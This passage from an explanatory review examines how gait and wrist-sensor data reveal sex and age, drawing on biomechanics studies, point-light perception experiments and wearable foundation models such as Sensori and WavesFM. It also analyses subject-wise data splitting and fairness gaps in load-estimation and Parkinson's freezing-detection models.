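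Correcting for height therefore does not remove sex from gait data. In *Decomposing biological motion*, Troje (2002) scaled 40 walkers to the same size, and a simple classifier still identified the sex of 33 correctly, compared with 37 before scaling. The same point applies to Lim and D'Souza's load model, which relies mainly on rotations of the torso and pelvis. They compare each person's walk with that person's unloaded walk, which cancels a constant percentage difference between the sexes but leaves any difference in how men and women respond to a load.

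Scaling stride length to leg length can even reverse the difference between the sexes. In Kwon and Shin's study, men and women walked barefoot at almost the same self-chosen speed, 1.17 and 1.15 metres per second. The men's strides were longer, at 1.27 metres compared with 1.20, but relative to leg length the women's were longer, at 1.45 compared with 1.39. If the values follow normal distributions, the AUROC for telling the sexes apart is about 0.66 with raw stride length and 0.63 with scaled stride length, so scaling makes the measurement only slightly less informative about sex.

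The result also depends on the formula used to adjust speed for leg length. Kwon and Shin divided speed by leg length and found that the women walked 8.6% faster by this measure. With the Froude formula, which uses the square root of leg length, their averages give a difference of only about 3%.

### How far the groups overlap in movement

Two groups can overlap heavily even when the difference between their averages is statistically significant. In Kwon and Shin's data, women pointed the foot down by an average of 21.2 degrees as it left the ground and men by 17.7, but the standard deviations were about 7 degrees. Using this angle alone to distinguish women from men would give an AUROC of about 0.64.

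Some angles at the hip and knee separate the sexes better. *Gender differences in gait kinematics for patients with knee osteoarthritis* (Phinyomark, Osis and colleagues, 2016) compared 112 measurements in 18 healthy men and 25 healthy women. The largest difference was in how far the thigh angles inwards while the foot is on the ground, which averaged 8.7 degrees in women and 5.4 in men. These averages were 1.43 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.84. This probably overstates the true difference, because it is the largest of 112 in a small sample. When the same researchers measured the corresponding angle in the 483 runners, the AUROC was only about 0.63 for the left leg and 0.69 for the right, although part of the change may be due to running rather than walking.

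No single joint angle in these studies predicts sex as well as height does among students. But a recording contains dozens of these angles, and combining several weak cues can predict sex better than any one of them alone.

### What people can tell from moving dots

Psychologists have studied the same question by asking people to judge sex from movement alone. In a point-light display, a viewer sees only dots at a walker's main joints. *Recognizing the sex of a walker from a dynamic point-light display* (Kozlowski and Cutting, 1977) reports the first such experiment on sex, in which viewers saw walkers from the side. They judged sex correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but could not do so from still displays. They did better than chance even when only the ankles were lit. Unusual walking speeds or arm swings generally made them less accurate.

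Barclay, Cutting and Kozlowski (1978), in *Temporal and spatial factors in gait perception that influence gender recognition*, found that viewers needed between 1.6 and 2.7 seconds, or roughly two full gait cycles, to recognize a walker's sex. When the display was upside down, viewers tended to mistake men for women and women for men, probably because they took the hips for shoulders and the shoulders for hips.

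In *A Biomechanical Invariant for Gait Perception*, Cutting, Proffitt and Kozlowski (1978) followed up this clue by measuring the same seven men and seven women, who were about equal in height and weight. The men's shoulders averaged 1.10 times the width of their hips, and the women's 0.99 times. This ratio correlated at 0.84 with how often viewers called each walker male, almost as high as the 0.86 for the walker's actual sex, so the walkers whom viewers misjudged tended to have builds closer to the other sex's.

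Viewers cannot see the width of a walker's shoulders from the side, but Cutting and colleagues argued that movement reveals it indirectly. The shoulders and hips turn in opposite directions with each step, so a dot on a broader shoulder travels further. The point around which the torso twists, which they called the centre of moment, also lies slightly lower in a person with broad shoulders. According to the slides for the University of Glasgow's *FIMS faculty lecture*, the psychologist Frank Pollick and his colleagues used databases of body measurements to estimate that a perfect observer using only this point would be right about a walker's sex 79% of the time. Because build affects movement, data from a sensor that records only motion can still contain information about the walker's skeleton.

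People identify a walker's sex more accurately from the front than from the side. *Motion information plays only a secondary role in sex identification* (Bobbert, Lemmens and Groeneveld, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which viewers were right 66% of the time from the side and 71% from the front or at an angle. Troje's 24 observers were right 76% of the time from the front and about 62% from the side. He found that men tend to hold their elbows further from the body and sway the upper body more from side to side. Physical measurements of torso sway are less consistent, and Bruening and colleagues found no significant sex difference in side-to-side tilt.

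Researchers disagree about how much movement contributes. Troje scaled his walkers to the same size and gave them all either the same average posture or the same average movement. From the side, observers did no better than guessing when the individual movement was removed. From the front, removing it raised their error rate only from 24% to 29%. Bobbert and colleagues kept the walkers' real sizes, joined the dots with lines and compared films with single frames, all from the front. Their 273 observers were right about 73% of the films and 71% of the still images. Observers who watched the films first did equally well with both.

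The results can be reconciled if movement matters most when body shape is hard to see. Bobbert and colleagues gave their observers more information about shape, and in an earlier experiment, those who said they relied on shoulder width were right more often than the rest (77% compared with 69%). Using animated walkers, Johnson and Tassinary (2005) also found in *Perceiving Sex Directly and Indirectly* that body shape strongly influenced judgements of sex. Movement influenced these judgements by affecting how masculine or feminine the walker seemed.

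Software could exceed these accuracy figures. The observers saw a flat picture for a few seconds and usually received no feedback, whereas a classifier can learn from three-dimensional measurements labeled with the correct answers.

### What changes with age

Walking speed and step length are the best-known signs of age in a person's walk. *Effects of age-related changes in trunk and lower limb range of motion* (2023) compared 64 older and 64 young adults, half of them women. The older group walked about 11% more slowly, averaging 1.37 metres per second compared with 1.54. Their steps were also shorter relative to body size, whereas scaling for body size removed the difference between men and women in Bruening's experiment.

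The age groups nevertheless overlapped heavily, and many older people in such a sample walk faster than many of the young. The standard deviations for speed were around 0.4 metres per second, more than twice the difference between the age groups, so speed distinguishes the groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Scaled step length does slightly better, at about 0.61 for men and 0.66 for women.

*Relationship between joint angles and gait parameters in healthy older adults* (2026), a study of people aged 60 to 80, cites a fall in walking speed of 12% to 16% per decade. If people lost even 12% in every decade from 30 to 70, they would have about 60% of their original speed left, far below the older group's 89%, so the steep part of the decline must come late in life. An 80-year-old is therefore likely to be easier to tell from a 60-year-old by gait than a 50-year-old from a 30-year-old, which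 matters for a model meant for people of working age.

Joint movement changes less uniformly with age. For *Influence of age and gender on gait kinematics of pelvis and hip*, Mullerpatan, Shetty and Agarwal (2025) filmed 200 healthy Indian adults aged 19 to 60. The inward angle of the thigh increased gradually with age in both sexes. Among the men, the forward and backward movement of the hip and pelvis did not change with age, but women over 30 moved the pelvis differently from younger women. A feature can therefore be a proxy for age in one sex and carry little information about age in the other.

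Older people's strides also tend to vary more from one to the next, though frailty and disease contribute much of this increase. Variability is an unreliable cue to age because, as Bruening and colleagues note, it is one of the few aspects of gait that differ between a treadmill and solid ground. If a dataset contained older patients recorded in a corridor and students recorded on a treadmill, a model could classify people as young because they walked on a treadmill.

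Most of these studies compare people of different ages at one point in time, so they cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of generation, such as differences in height or past work. They also recruit mainly healthy volunteers, which probably makes the average decline look smaller than it is.

### Anatomy or learned habit

Anatomy clearly explains the differences in height and hand size, and much of the difference in step length. The causes of the differences in joint movement are less certain. Women have broader pelvises on average, which changes the angle of the thigh and may affect how the hip muscles work. *Relationship between Muscle Strength and Gait Parameters* (2023) also reports a suggestion that a proportionally shorter foot must point further down to lift the heel by the same amount.

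Ankle flexibility may contribute too. In a subgroup of 23 people, Kwon and Shin found that women could point the foot down by 55.8 degrees and men by 42.0. People with more flexible ankles also extended the foot further as it left the ground, with a correlation of 0.58. Kwon and Shin think this helps women, who have shorter legs, to match men's speed. Bruening and colleagues' results count against that as a full explanation. The ankle and pelvis differences remained when speeds were scaled to leg length, and neither ankle nor pelvis movement helped to predict step length.

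The rival explanation is that boys and girls learn to walk differently. Habit could plausibly affect how people hold their elbows, swing their arms or sway, and women may match men's walking speed partly for social reasons. One woman in Cutting and colleagues' study never swung her arms, and viewers called her male 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Her case shows how well an individual style can hide a walker's sex, but it doesn't show where such styles come from.

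Bruening and colleagues designed their experiment partly to separate the two explanations. They expected learned differences to fade as people ran faster and had less freedom to choose how they moved. Most of the differences persisted or grew, which they take as evidence that inherent factors predominate. This argument assumes that learned habits fade with effort. But a way of moving practised since childhood may be automatic and persist in a sprint, and the researchers say only that the differences are probably not under conscious control. They did not test whether people with broader pelvises moved them more, which would have tested the anatomical explanation more directly.

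Women showed more ankle movement than men both among American students wearing identical shoes and among barefoot Koreans, which gives some further support to an anatomical explanation. The shoes worn during testing cannot explain this difference, but years of wearing different shoes might. A stronger test would compare children before and after puberty, or adults from societies with very different expectations of how women and men should walk.

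### How circumstances change the cues

A model can use a difference as a proxy for sex or age whether it comes from anatomy or habit. A learned habit may vary more between workplaces or countries than the shape of a pelvis does, which would make it a less reliable proxy in a new setting.

Walking speed alone can change the strength of a cue. In Bruening and colleagues' experiment, the sex difference in pelvic rotation was small at slow speeds and grew as people walked faster, so data from people strolling may reveal less about sex than data from the same people hurrying. Older people tend to walk more slowly, so this cue may be weaker among them, and a test on students could overstate it. Footwear can change how the foot and ankle move, so Bruening and colleagues gave everyone the same shoes. Warehouse workers choose their own shoes or wear what the job requires, and if men and women wear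 different types, the shoes also become a proxy for sex.

Illness may reduce the difference between the sexes. Phinyomark and colleagues found that men and women differed in the inward angle of the thigh by 0.81 standard deviations among 100 people with knee osteoarthritis, compared with 1.43 in the healthy group. This lowers the AUROC for predicting sex from that angle from about 0.84 to 0.72. The reduction is uncertain because the healthy group was small and neither men nor women with arthritis differed significantly from healthy people of their own sex on any single measurement.

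## How accurately can sex and age be recovered from sensor data?

A model can predict a person's sex almost without error from wrist acceleration alone. The strongest evidence comes from Wang, McGagh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement*. They trained a model called Sensori on recordings of daily life, without sex or age labels, and then predicted both from its representations. For sex, the AUROC was 0.996 in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and between 0.969 and 0.988 in three other groups from China, England and the United States. The correlation between predicted and actual age ranged from 0.68 to 0.85.

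### How Sensori condenses a day

Each recording measures acceleration along three axes. The researchers reduced it to 10 readings a second, which gives 864,000 readings per axis per day. A neural network condenses each minute into a list of numbers, and averaging these lists in groups of five leaves 288. A transformer, a network that relates each part of a sequence to the other parts, then processes the whole day. A final average gives one list of 768 numbers that represents the day.

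Sensori learned from two tasks. In the first, the researchers hid half of the five-minute pieces, and the model had to pick the piece that belonged in each gap from among pieces of the same day. In the second, it had to give similar representations to two days from the same person and different ones to days from different people. The second task rewards encoding any trait that stays constant from day to day and varies between people, such as sex.

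A smaller experiment with 10,000 participants suggests that a model learns most of the information about sex even when it trains only on the first task, filling gaps in a day's movement. The researchers scored the prediction of sex with macro F1, which combines missed and false identifications and averages the result over both sexes. Training on the first task alone gave 0.891, and adding the second raised this to 0.903. Doubling the size of the network raised it further, to 0.930.

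The researchers also tried grouping people of similar age, sex and body mass index during the second task, so that the model would have to distinguish them by other characteristics. They dropped this because it did not noticeably improve performance.

For the main test, they trained the network on 91,037 people from the British and Chinese studies and kept another 31,603 for evaluation. They split the UK Biobank by region, using most of England for training and Scotland, Wales and two cities in north-east England for testing. They then froze the network and used only the British training data to fit linear probes, which predict sex or age from a weighted sum of the 768 numbers. They applied these probes unchanged to all the other data.

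The table compares a probe of Sensori with the same kind of probe given only the mean and standard deviation of acceleration, which describe how much a person moves and how much that varies.

| Study | Women in study | Sex AUROC, mean and SD only | Sex AUROC, Sensori | Age correlation, mean and SD only | Age correlation, Sensori |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 56% | 0.630 | 0.996 | 0.292 | 0.837 |
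| China Kadoorie Biobank | 65% | 0.636 | 0.969 | 0.393 | 0.765 |
| English Longitudinal Study of Ageing | 56% | 0.600 | 0.988 | 0.427 | 0.846 |
| US health survey (NHANES) | 52% | 0.535 | 0.976 | 0.386 | 0.677 |

An AUROC is not the percentage of people whose sex a classifier gets right. If the probe's scores follow normal distributions with the same spread in each sex, and the cutoff lies midway between the averages, the share it gets right is

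Accuracy = Φ(d / 2), where d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For the UK Biobank, d is about 3.75 standard deviations and the accuracy is about 97%. For the Chinese study, the accuracy is about 91%. An AUROC of 0.630 corresponds to an accuracy of only 59%, not much better than guessing. Height alone gives an AUROC of about 0.98 among the American students described earlier and about 0.86 among the Canadian runners. A recording of wrist movement can be as informative about sex as height, which most developers would recognise as a proxy.

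The probe also worked under conditions it had not been trained for. In the American survey, people wore a different device on the other wrist, and the device's power-saving mode removed information about periods of little movement. The network was trained on data from the Chinese study but not from the English ageing study, yet the AUROC for sex was higher in the English study. Similarity to the British participants used to fit the probe may matter more than whether the network was trained on data from the same study.

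Age was harder to predict in the American survey than in the other three. The device, the choice of wrist and differences in how Americans spend their days are more likely explanations than a narrow range of ages, which can lower a correlation. This survey had the widest range of the four, with the middle half of its participants between 51 and 67.

Most of these figures use the average of all of a person's valid days, usually up to a week. The number of days hardly matters for sex, because a single day in the UK Biobank already gave an AUROC of 0.995. Age predictions kept improving with more days.

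### What simple summaries miss

Men and women in these studies differ little in how much they move, so the information about sex must lie mainly in how and when they move. Average acceleration discards this information, so two people with the same average can differ in the rhythm of their steps, how they use their hands and when they are active.

A weak result from a simple test gives only a lower limit on proxy capacity. A developer who checked only the average and standard deviation would have found an AUROC of about 0.6 and might have concluded that the recordings revealed little about sex, but the same recordings gave 0.97 or more with a better model.

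Replacing the raw recording with a few summaries hides most of the information about sex, but it also removes information that a health model needs. Wang and colleagues tested this with ten self-reported aspects of health, such as tiredness and shortness of breath. Compared with the mean and standard deviation alone, daily and hourly measures of steps, sleep and activity raised the average AUROC by 0.026, and Sensori raised it by 0.048.

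Richer summaries, moreover, can reveal sex very well. This is clear from two other models, both of which use more than acceleration.

### What other wearable models encode

*Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Apple's researchers built from measurements the company's watches and phones had already calculated. The inputs are 27 hourly quantities, including steps, heart rate, walking speed, step length and body weight. The training data covered 161,855 people in an American study, with an average age of 41. A linear probe then predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.999 and age with an average error of 3.67 years. No person appeared in both the training and the test data. About 63% of the people with a recorded sex were men, but this does not inflate the AUROC.

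Simple summaries worked much better here than they did for Sensori. The mean and standard deviation of each of the 27 quantities gave an AUROC of 0.931 for sex, although the average error for age was 7.89 years. Several of these quantities are direct clues to body build. Others may contain information about sex because, as Erturk and colleagues warn, the algorithms that calculate some of the inputs use age and sex. They do not say which inputs. Calories burned at rest are a likely example, since the usual formulas include both. If so, a developer who deleted the sex column would leave some information about sex in the calories column. This also means that 0.999 overstates what the sensors alone reveal.

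Google's *WavesFM* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses raw signals from acceleration and photoplethysmography, which measures the pulse by shining light into the skin. One network learned from 15-second pieces of recordings from 324,000 people, and a second learned how these pieces follow one another over a week. The researchers then tested the model on a separate study of 11,736 Fitbit users, again making sure that no one's data appeared in both the training and test sets. The AUROC was 0.996 for sex and 0.959 for whether someone was 50 or older.

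They also trained a version on 19 expert-designed features, such as heart rate, pulse regularity and arm tilt. It reached an AUROC of 0.975 for sex and 0.881 for age. Expert-designed features therefore do little to hide sex or age if a capable model can combine enough of them over time.

Extracting this information requires few labels. When Cao and colleagues fitted their probes on a tenth of the labelled training data, about a thousand people, the AUROC for sex fell only from 0.996 to 0.992.

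| Model | Data | Sex, simpler features | Sex, learned representation | Age, simpler features | Age, learned representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensori, UK Biobank | Wrist acceleration | 0.630 | 0.996 | Correlation 0.292 | Correlation 0.837 |
| WavesFM | Pulse and acceleration | 0.975 | 0.996 | AUROC 0.881 (50 or older) | AUROC 0.959 (50 or older) |
| Apple's model | 27 hourly quantities | 0.931 | 0.999 | Error 7.89 years | Error 3.67 years |

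Sensori's simpler features consist of two statistics, while Apple's consist of 54 and those for WavesFM pass through a trained network. Sensori's low figure therefore comes from an unusually crude summary.

Developers of such models often treat the ability to predict age and sex as a sign of quality. Apple's team compared nine designs by how well they predicted age, with average errors from 4.05 to 6.21 years, and developed the best one further. They reasoned that a good representation should contain age because it is related to many illnesses. Wang and colleagues also used predictions of age, sex and body mass index, along with measures of activity, to choose between versions of Sensori. Choosing models this way favours designs that encode these attributes well.

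Sensori is free to download, so other developers could use its 768 numbers to predict, for example, fitness for a job. They could truthfully say that sex was not an input, even though a weighted sum of the inputs would reveal it. The job model might or might not use that information.

### Why larger models gain less from being told age and sex

If a model can infer someone's age and sex, giving it these facts should add little. Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues at Google (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* with SensorFM, the largest of the four models. They trained it on more than a trillion minutes of data from five million people, collected by five types of sensor in Fitbit and Pixel watches and summarised minute by minute.

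Researchers built four versions of a neural network, with 100,000 to 100 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and trained the larger versions on more data. They tested each version on 35 tasks, such as predicting diabetes, depression or blood pressure problems, using data from 13,985 other people. Predictions of age and build improved steadily with model size.

| Parameters | Correlation with age | Average error, years | Correlation with height | Correlation with weight |
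|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.716 | 7.0 | 0.485 | 0.362 |
| 1 million | 0.759 | 6.5 | 0.518 | 0.455 |
| 10 million | 0.843 | 5.4 | 0.634 | 0.700 |
| 100 million | 0.920 | 3.9 | 0.675 | 0.809 |

When the researchers plotted the largest model's representations as a map, they saw clear patterns by gender, age and body mass index, even though sex was not one of the 35 tasks.

They also added demographic facts to the inputs and measured how much the predictions improved. On 33 of the 35 tasks, the largest model gained less than any smaller version. They suggest that the largest model may already have learned these traits from the sensor data. If that is right, deleting the demographic columns might make a real difference for a small model, but would mostly remove information that a large model already gets from the sensors.

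The rising correlation with age supports the researchers' explanation but does not prove it. A larger model may also detect illness more directly, for example from changes in sleep or heart rate, which would leave less for age and sex to add even if the model had not inferred them. A stronger test would remove the information about age and sex from the representations and check whether the demographic columns became more useful. The sensor data also did not fully replace those columns, since adding them still improved the largest model's predictions on 22 of 30 tasks, though usually modestly.

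Inferring age is especially useful for some tasks. Doctors calculate certain heart disease risk scores partly from a patient's age and sex, so a model that learns to predict such a score without these inputs must estimate them or find substitutes. The correlation between SensorFM's predictions and one of these scores rose from 0.542 in the smallest version of the model to 0.730 in the largest.

WavesFM used weeks of sensor data to predict who had recently taken a phosphodiesterase inhibitor, the class of drugs that includes Viagra, with an AUROC of 0.731. A simple model given only age, sex and body mass index reached 0.744. A model that inferred only age, sex and build from sensor data could therefore do about as well as WavesFM, so training on this task can reward a model for using those traits.

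### How recognising people inflates accuracy

Long before these models, Riaz, Vögele and colleagues (2015) tested in *One Small Step for a Man* whether sex and age could be recovered from much less data, a single step recorded by a single inertial sensor. They recorded 26 people with sensors on the chest, lower back, wrist and ankle, cut the recordings into steps and trained random forests on each sensor's data separately.

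One study tested classifiers on the same data in two ways. When the steps were split at random between training and test sets, the classifiers identified sex correctly 87% to 93% of the time. When all of a person's steps were kept in the same set, accuracy fell to between 77% and 88%. Accuracy for age fell much further.

The random split gave higher figures because the classifier could recognise people from their other steps. The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that a classifier recognises the walker in a share k of the test steps and then always gives the right answer. For the remaining steps, it is right with probability a, its accuracy on strangers. Its measured accuracy is then

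k + (1 − k) × a

The table applies this formula to three invented classifiers.

| Task | Accuracy on strangers | Measured accuracy if it recognises 40% of steps | Measured accuracy if it recognises 80% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, with real knowledge | 80% | 88% | 96% |
| Sex, by guessing | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Three equal age groups, by guessing | 33% | 60% | 87% |

The second classifier has learned nothing about how men and women walk, but it appears to be right 90% of the time. The third shows why accuracy can fall more for age than for sex when researchers switch to a subject-wise split. Guessing succeeds less often when there are more categories, so recognizing individual people can account for more of the measured accuracy. With only 26 people, each age group also contains few examples, and the classifier may learn those individuals' habits rather than traits typical of their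 age.

Riaz and colleagues' subject-wise results are well above guessing, so a single step contains information about sex. They are close to the 83% that Troje's classifier achieved with walkers scaled to the same size. But 26 people are too few for a precise estimate. If each person counts as one independent case, a result of 77% or 88% has a margin of error of roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. The differences between sensor positions could easily be due to chance.

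Recognition of individuals would be an even greater risk with the newer models, because some are explicitly trained to tell people apart. Wang and colleagues compared Sensori's representations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The median was 0.94 for two days from the same person and 0.61 for days from different people. Comparing a weekday with a weekend day made almost no difference. If days had been split at random between training and test sets, a probe could easily have matched a test day to a person in the training set whose sex was already known, instead of inferring sex from the data. The tests of Sensori, WavesFM and Apple's model all used subject-wise splits, so their near-perfect results for sex cannot come from recognising individuals.

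### What limits comparison between the results

The rise in accuracy from about 80% in 2015 to about 97% in 2026 probably reflects some progress in machine learning, since Sensori clearly outperformed older measures on the same recordings, but the task also became easier. Riaz and colleagues' classifiers received one step, while the median participant in the UK Biobank took almost 8,000 steps a day and also ate, worked and slept with the sensor on. Repetition averages out the random variation in a single step, and each additional activity can contribute another weak cue.

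Body size is the most obvious confounder. When two people swing their arms through the same angle in the same time, the acceleration at the wrist is proportional to arm length, so a 10% longer arm produces 10% more acceleration. None of the four wearable studies reports how well its model distinguishes men from women of the same height, so the models may be detecting size as well as differences in how men and women move. Either can serve as a proxy for sex, but a model that relies on size is most likely to misclassify tall women and short men.

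Daily routine is another possible source of information. If women in a study do more of the cooking or men more of the manual work, a full day's recording will show it. In the comparison with conventional measures, adding the hour of day at which people walked, slept or were active generally improved predictions, which gives this idea some support. Differences in routine may help explain why Sensori's AUROC for sex was lower in China than in Britain, although the two populations also differ in build.

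Devices can introduce clues unrelated to the body. Apple's model receives the 27 quantities and a record of which ones are missing in each hour. Wrist temperature is available only from newer watches, and the fitness estimate requires outdoor workouts. If men and women in the study tended to own different watches or exercise differently, the pattern of missing data alone could help reveal sex. Within each study used for Sensori, all participants wore the same type of device, so this explanation does not apply there. In short gait experiments, clothing and shoes could provide similar clues.

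The samples also limit the conclusions. The UK Biobank and its Chinese counterpart attract volunteers who are healthier than average, and the median age was at least 59 in all four of Sensori's studies. Apple's participants were younger, but all owned an iPhone and an Apple Watch and had chosen to join a study. Apple's study also excluded the roughly 2% of people who had recorded another sex or none from its test of sex prediction, so the AUROC of 0.999 does not measure accuracy for them.

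None of these figures apply directly to Lim and D'Souza's load model, whose nine features come from short walks and are measured relative to each person's unloaded walk. The subject-wise results for a single step are a closer comparison than those for a full day at home, but Riaz and colleagues used raw movement, and their participants did not carry a box. Finding out how much the nine features reveal about sex requires testing them with a subject-wise split.

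## Do sensor models that never see sex or age still make different errors by group?

Many of them do. Models that estimate loads, detect walking or recognise hand gestures from sensor data alone have shown error gaps between men and women, or between younger and older people. But the group with the larger errors varies, and some models show no gap. Some apparent age gaps come largely from slow walking or from how researchers collected the data, and many of the studies are too small to measure a gap precisely.

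### Men's heavy loads look lighter than they are

Lim and D'Souza trained their load model on equal numbers of men and women, which they describe as the typical way to make an algorithm fair. Participants aged 18 to 55 walked 10 metres twice with each load, at a speed they chose. The model classified 74.2% of the men's walks correctly and 80.0% of the women's. The table shows the model's predictions in the 20 rounds of testing.

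| Actual load | Group | Predicted no load | Predicted 13.6 kg | Predicted 22.7 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Men | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| None | Women | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 13.6 kg | Men | 7 | 29 | 4 |
| 13.6 kg | Women | 2 | 25 | 13 |
| 22.7 kg | Men | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| 22.7 kg | Women | 2 | 7 | 31 |

The model made 23 errors for men and 20 for women, but they tended to go in opposite directions. It mistook the heavier box for the lighter one in 19 of 40 trials for men and 7 of 40 for women, and made the opposite mistake in 4 trials for men and 13 for women.

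The perfect scores for unloaded walks mean little, because the features measure change from those same walks. When unloaded walks are excluded, accuracy falls to 61% for men and 70% for women. The model underestimated the men's loads by an average of 3.6 kg and the women's by 1.7 kg, a gap of 1.9 kg. It overestimated the men's loads by 0.5 kg and the women's by 1.5 kg, a gap of 1.0 kg in the other direction.

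Such errors matter because safety specialists could combine the predicted loads with posture data to estimate the strain on a worker's lower back. Suppose a worker carries 100 boxes in a shift and the model makes errors at the rates in the table.

| Boxes carried | True total | Estimate for a man | Estimate for a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 22.7 kg | 2,270 kg | 1,780 kg | 2,000 kg |
| 100 of 13.6 kg | 1,360 kg | 1,210 kg | 1,590 kg |

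The man's work with heavy boxes looks 22% lighter than it is, so his risk of injury could go unnoticed. The woman's work with lighter boxes looks 17% heavier than it is.

### Separate models helped only the women

Lim and D'Souza think the likely cause is that carrying a load changed the men's torso and pelvis movement less than the women's. For example, both sexes tilted the pelvis from side to side less as the load grew, but the difference in tilt between the two loads was larger in women. A man with the heavier box can therefore resemble a woman with the lighter one, so the same reading means different things in each group, as in the earlier sway example.

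That does not appear to be the whole problem, because training separate models for men and women helped only the women. The women's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.0%, and the number of trials in which the model mistook their lighter box for the heavier one fell from 13 to 6. The men's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 68.3%. Their model still mistook the heavier box for the lighter one in 18 trials, and the opposite mistake rose from 4 trials to 10. If men's movement changes little between the two loads, even a model trained only on men will struggle to tell the loads apart. Each separate model was also trained on half as many people, which may explain why the men's results got worse. Adding sex as an input to the model trained on everyone would have avoided this loss of training data, but Lim and D'Souza did not report such a test.

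Body weight could also matter. The heavier box was 32% of the average woman's weight in the study and 29% of the average man's. Lim and D'Souza cite a 2013 experiment by Silder, Delp and Besier in which men and women adapted their hips, knees and ankles to a load in similar ways after adjustment for body weight. But the difference between 32% and 29% is small, so weight alone probably does not explain the gap.

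None of these results shows that the model used a proxy for sex, because a model that cannot distinguish men from women can make the same kind of error. If the shared model had reliably inferred which walkers were women, it could have matched the women-only model, but it did not. This is only weak evidence against proxy use, because the difference between the two models was five percentage points among 11 women and could be due to chance.

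### How much 22 people can show

The 40 trials in each row of the first table are not independent. Each sex made 22 walks with each load, two per person, and in each of the 20 rounds the researchers tested the model on one man and one woman chosen at random. If the draws were independent, about nine of the 11 men would have been tested, some of them several times. Someone whose movement hardly changes under a load would produce the same mistake each time they were chosen.

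The model underestimated the heavier box 30 percentage points more often for men than for women, but the certainty of this result depends heavily on whether each person's trials are independent. If all 40 trials in each group were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 19 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. If each of the 11 people in each group counted only once, the margin would be about 37 points, and the true difference could be zero. The right margin is probably somewhere in between.

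### Detecting freezing in Parkinson's disease

A larger set of data comes from people with Parkinson's disease, who are sometimes suddenly unable to step forward. This symptom, called freezing of gait, often causes falls, but doctors rarely see it during a short appointment. A worn sensor could record how often it happens. Odonga, Esper and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for Phenotype-Driven Disparities in Freezing of Gait Detection*, tested models that detect freezing from sensors on the lower back or legs. They used four public datasets with 145 patients, 31% of them women.

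The researchers trained a random forest and two neural networks to decide whether each 3- to 4.5-second piece of a recording showed freezing. They split the data by subject and later added two models that other teams had trained on general movement data. They compared men with women, older patients with younger ones, and patients who had had the disease longer with those who had had it for less time. They also compared tremulous freezing, where the legs tremble, with akinetic freezing, where there is little movement.

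They calculated the parity ratio for the share of pieces flagged as freezing. They also calculated an equalized-odds ratio, which is the lower of the corresponding ratios for true and false positive rates. Following the 80% rule, they treated any ratio below 0.8 as unfair. The table gives the range of averages for the first three models.

| Groups compared | Parity ratio | Equalized-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
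| Men and women | 0.41–0.51 | 0.24–0.37 |
| Older and younger | 0.46–0.49 | 0.29–0.42 |
| Longer and shorter disease | 0.43–0.51 | 0.29–0.41 |
| Tremulous and akinetic freezing | 0.44–0.54 | Not applicable |

The share of real freezing episodes detected differed by 12 to 23 percentage points between types of freezing. An equalized-odds ratio can't be calculated for these types, because it also compares false-alarm rates, and a false alarm can't be assigned to a type.

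These ratios are hard to interpret. They do not show which group fared worse, and even a perfect detector would fail parity if the groups truly freeze at different rates. Small test sets also push the ratios down, because the smaller rate is always divided by the larger, so any chance difference between groups brings the ratio below 1. Suppose half of all patients freeze 10% of the time and half freeze 30% of the time, regardless of sex, and a detector makes no errors. In a test set of one man and one woman, the parity ratio would be 1 half the time and 0.33 the other half, averaging 0.67. The smallest dataset had only three women, one in each of its three test sets.

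Chance may therefore explain much of the apparent unfairness. It would also explain why sex, age and disease duration all gave similar ratios. The ratios were mostly higher in the largest dataset, which had 62 patients. Odonga and colleagues attribute this to better representation of each group, but larger test sets would also reduce the effect of chance. Even with 19 men and 16 women, one dataset had parity ratios for sex of only 0.33 to 0.46. Its recordings averaged about four minutes per patient, which leaves few episodes to compare.

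The gap between types of freezing has more support. On average, 82% of the freezing in these datasets was tremulous, so the models had fewer akinetic examples to learn from. Odonga and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, in which a detector agreed with expert raters more closely on tremulous freezing (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on akinetic freezing (0.78).

### Which remedies narrowed the gaps

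Odonga and colleagues tried four remedies. The first sets a separate cut-off for each group, which requires knowing a patient's group. The second, adversarial debiasing, trains another network to predict the patient's group from the detector's representation and penalises the detector when that network succeeds. The third trains the detector on other freezing datasets beforehand. The fourth starts from a large model trained on general movement data from either the UK Biobank or the American health survey NHANES.

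The table shows the average change in each measure. Cells with two figures give one for each network. Before any remedy, the average F1, a score that combines missed episodes and false alarms, was 0.58 for the random forest and about 0.68 for each network.

| Remedy | F1 | Parity ratio | Equalized-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs (random forest) | −0.011 | −0.126 | +0.063 |
| Adversarial debiasing, one attribute at a time | −0.011, −0.017 | +0.005, −0.002 | −0.014, −0.021 |
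| Other freezing datasets first (networks) | +0.024, +0.017 | +0.037, +0.037 | +0.045, +0.045 |
| Model trained on UK Biobank | +0.015 | +0.027 | −0.005 |
| Model trained on NHANES | −0.074 | +0.159 | +0.131 |

Only training on other freezing datasets improved all three measures, and it did so only for the networks. The random forest got slightly worse on all three. The networks' gains were small and left the average ratios far below 0.8. The paper's summary reports p-values below 0.01 for the fairness gains, but in its comparison of averages across the four datasets, no result is significant at the usual 0.05 level. With four pairs, the smallest p-value this test can produce is 1/16, or 0.0625, so no result could have reached that level.

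The NHANES model had the largest fairness gains, probably in part because it was a poor detector. On the largest dataset, its parity ratio exceeded 0.8 for all four comparisons, but F1 fell from 0.722 to 0.558. Tossing a coin for each piece of the recording would treat every group alike and give an F1 of about 0.48.

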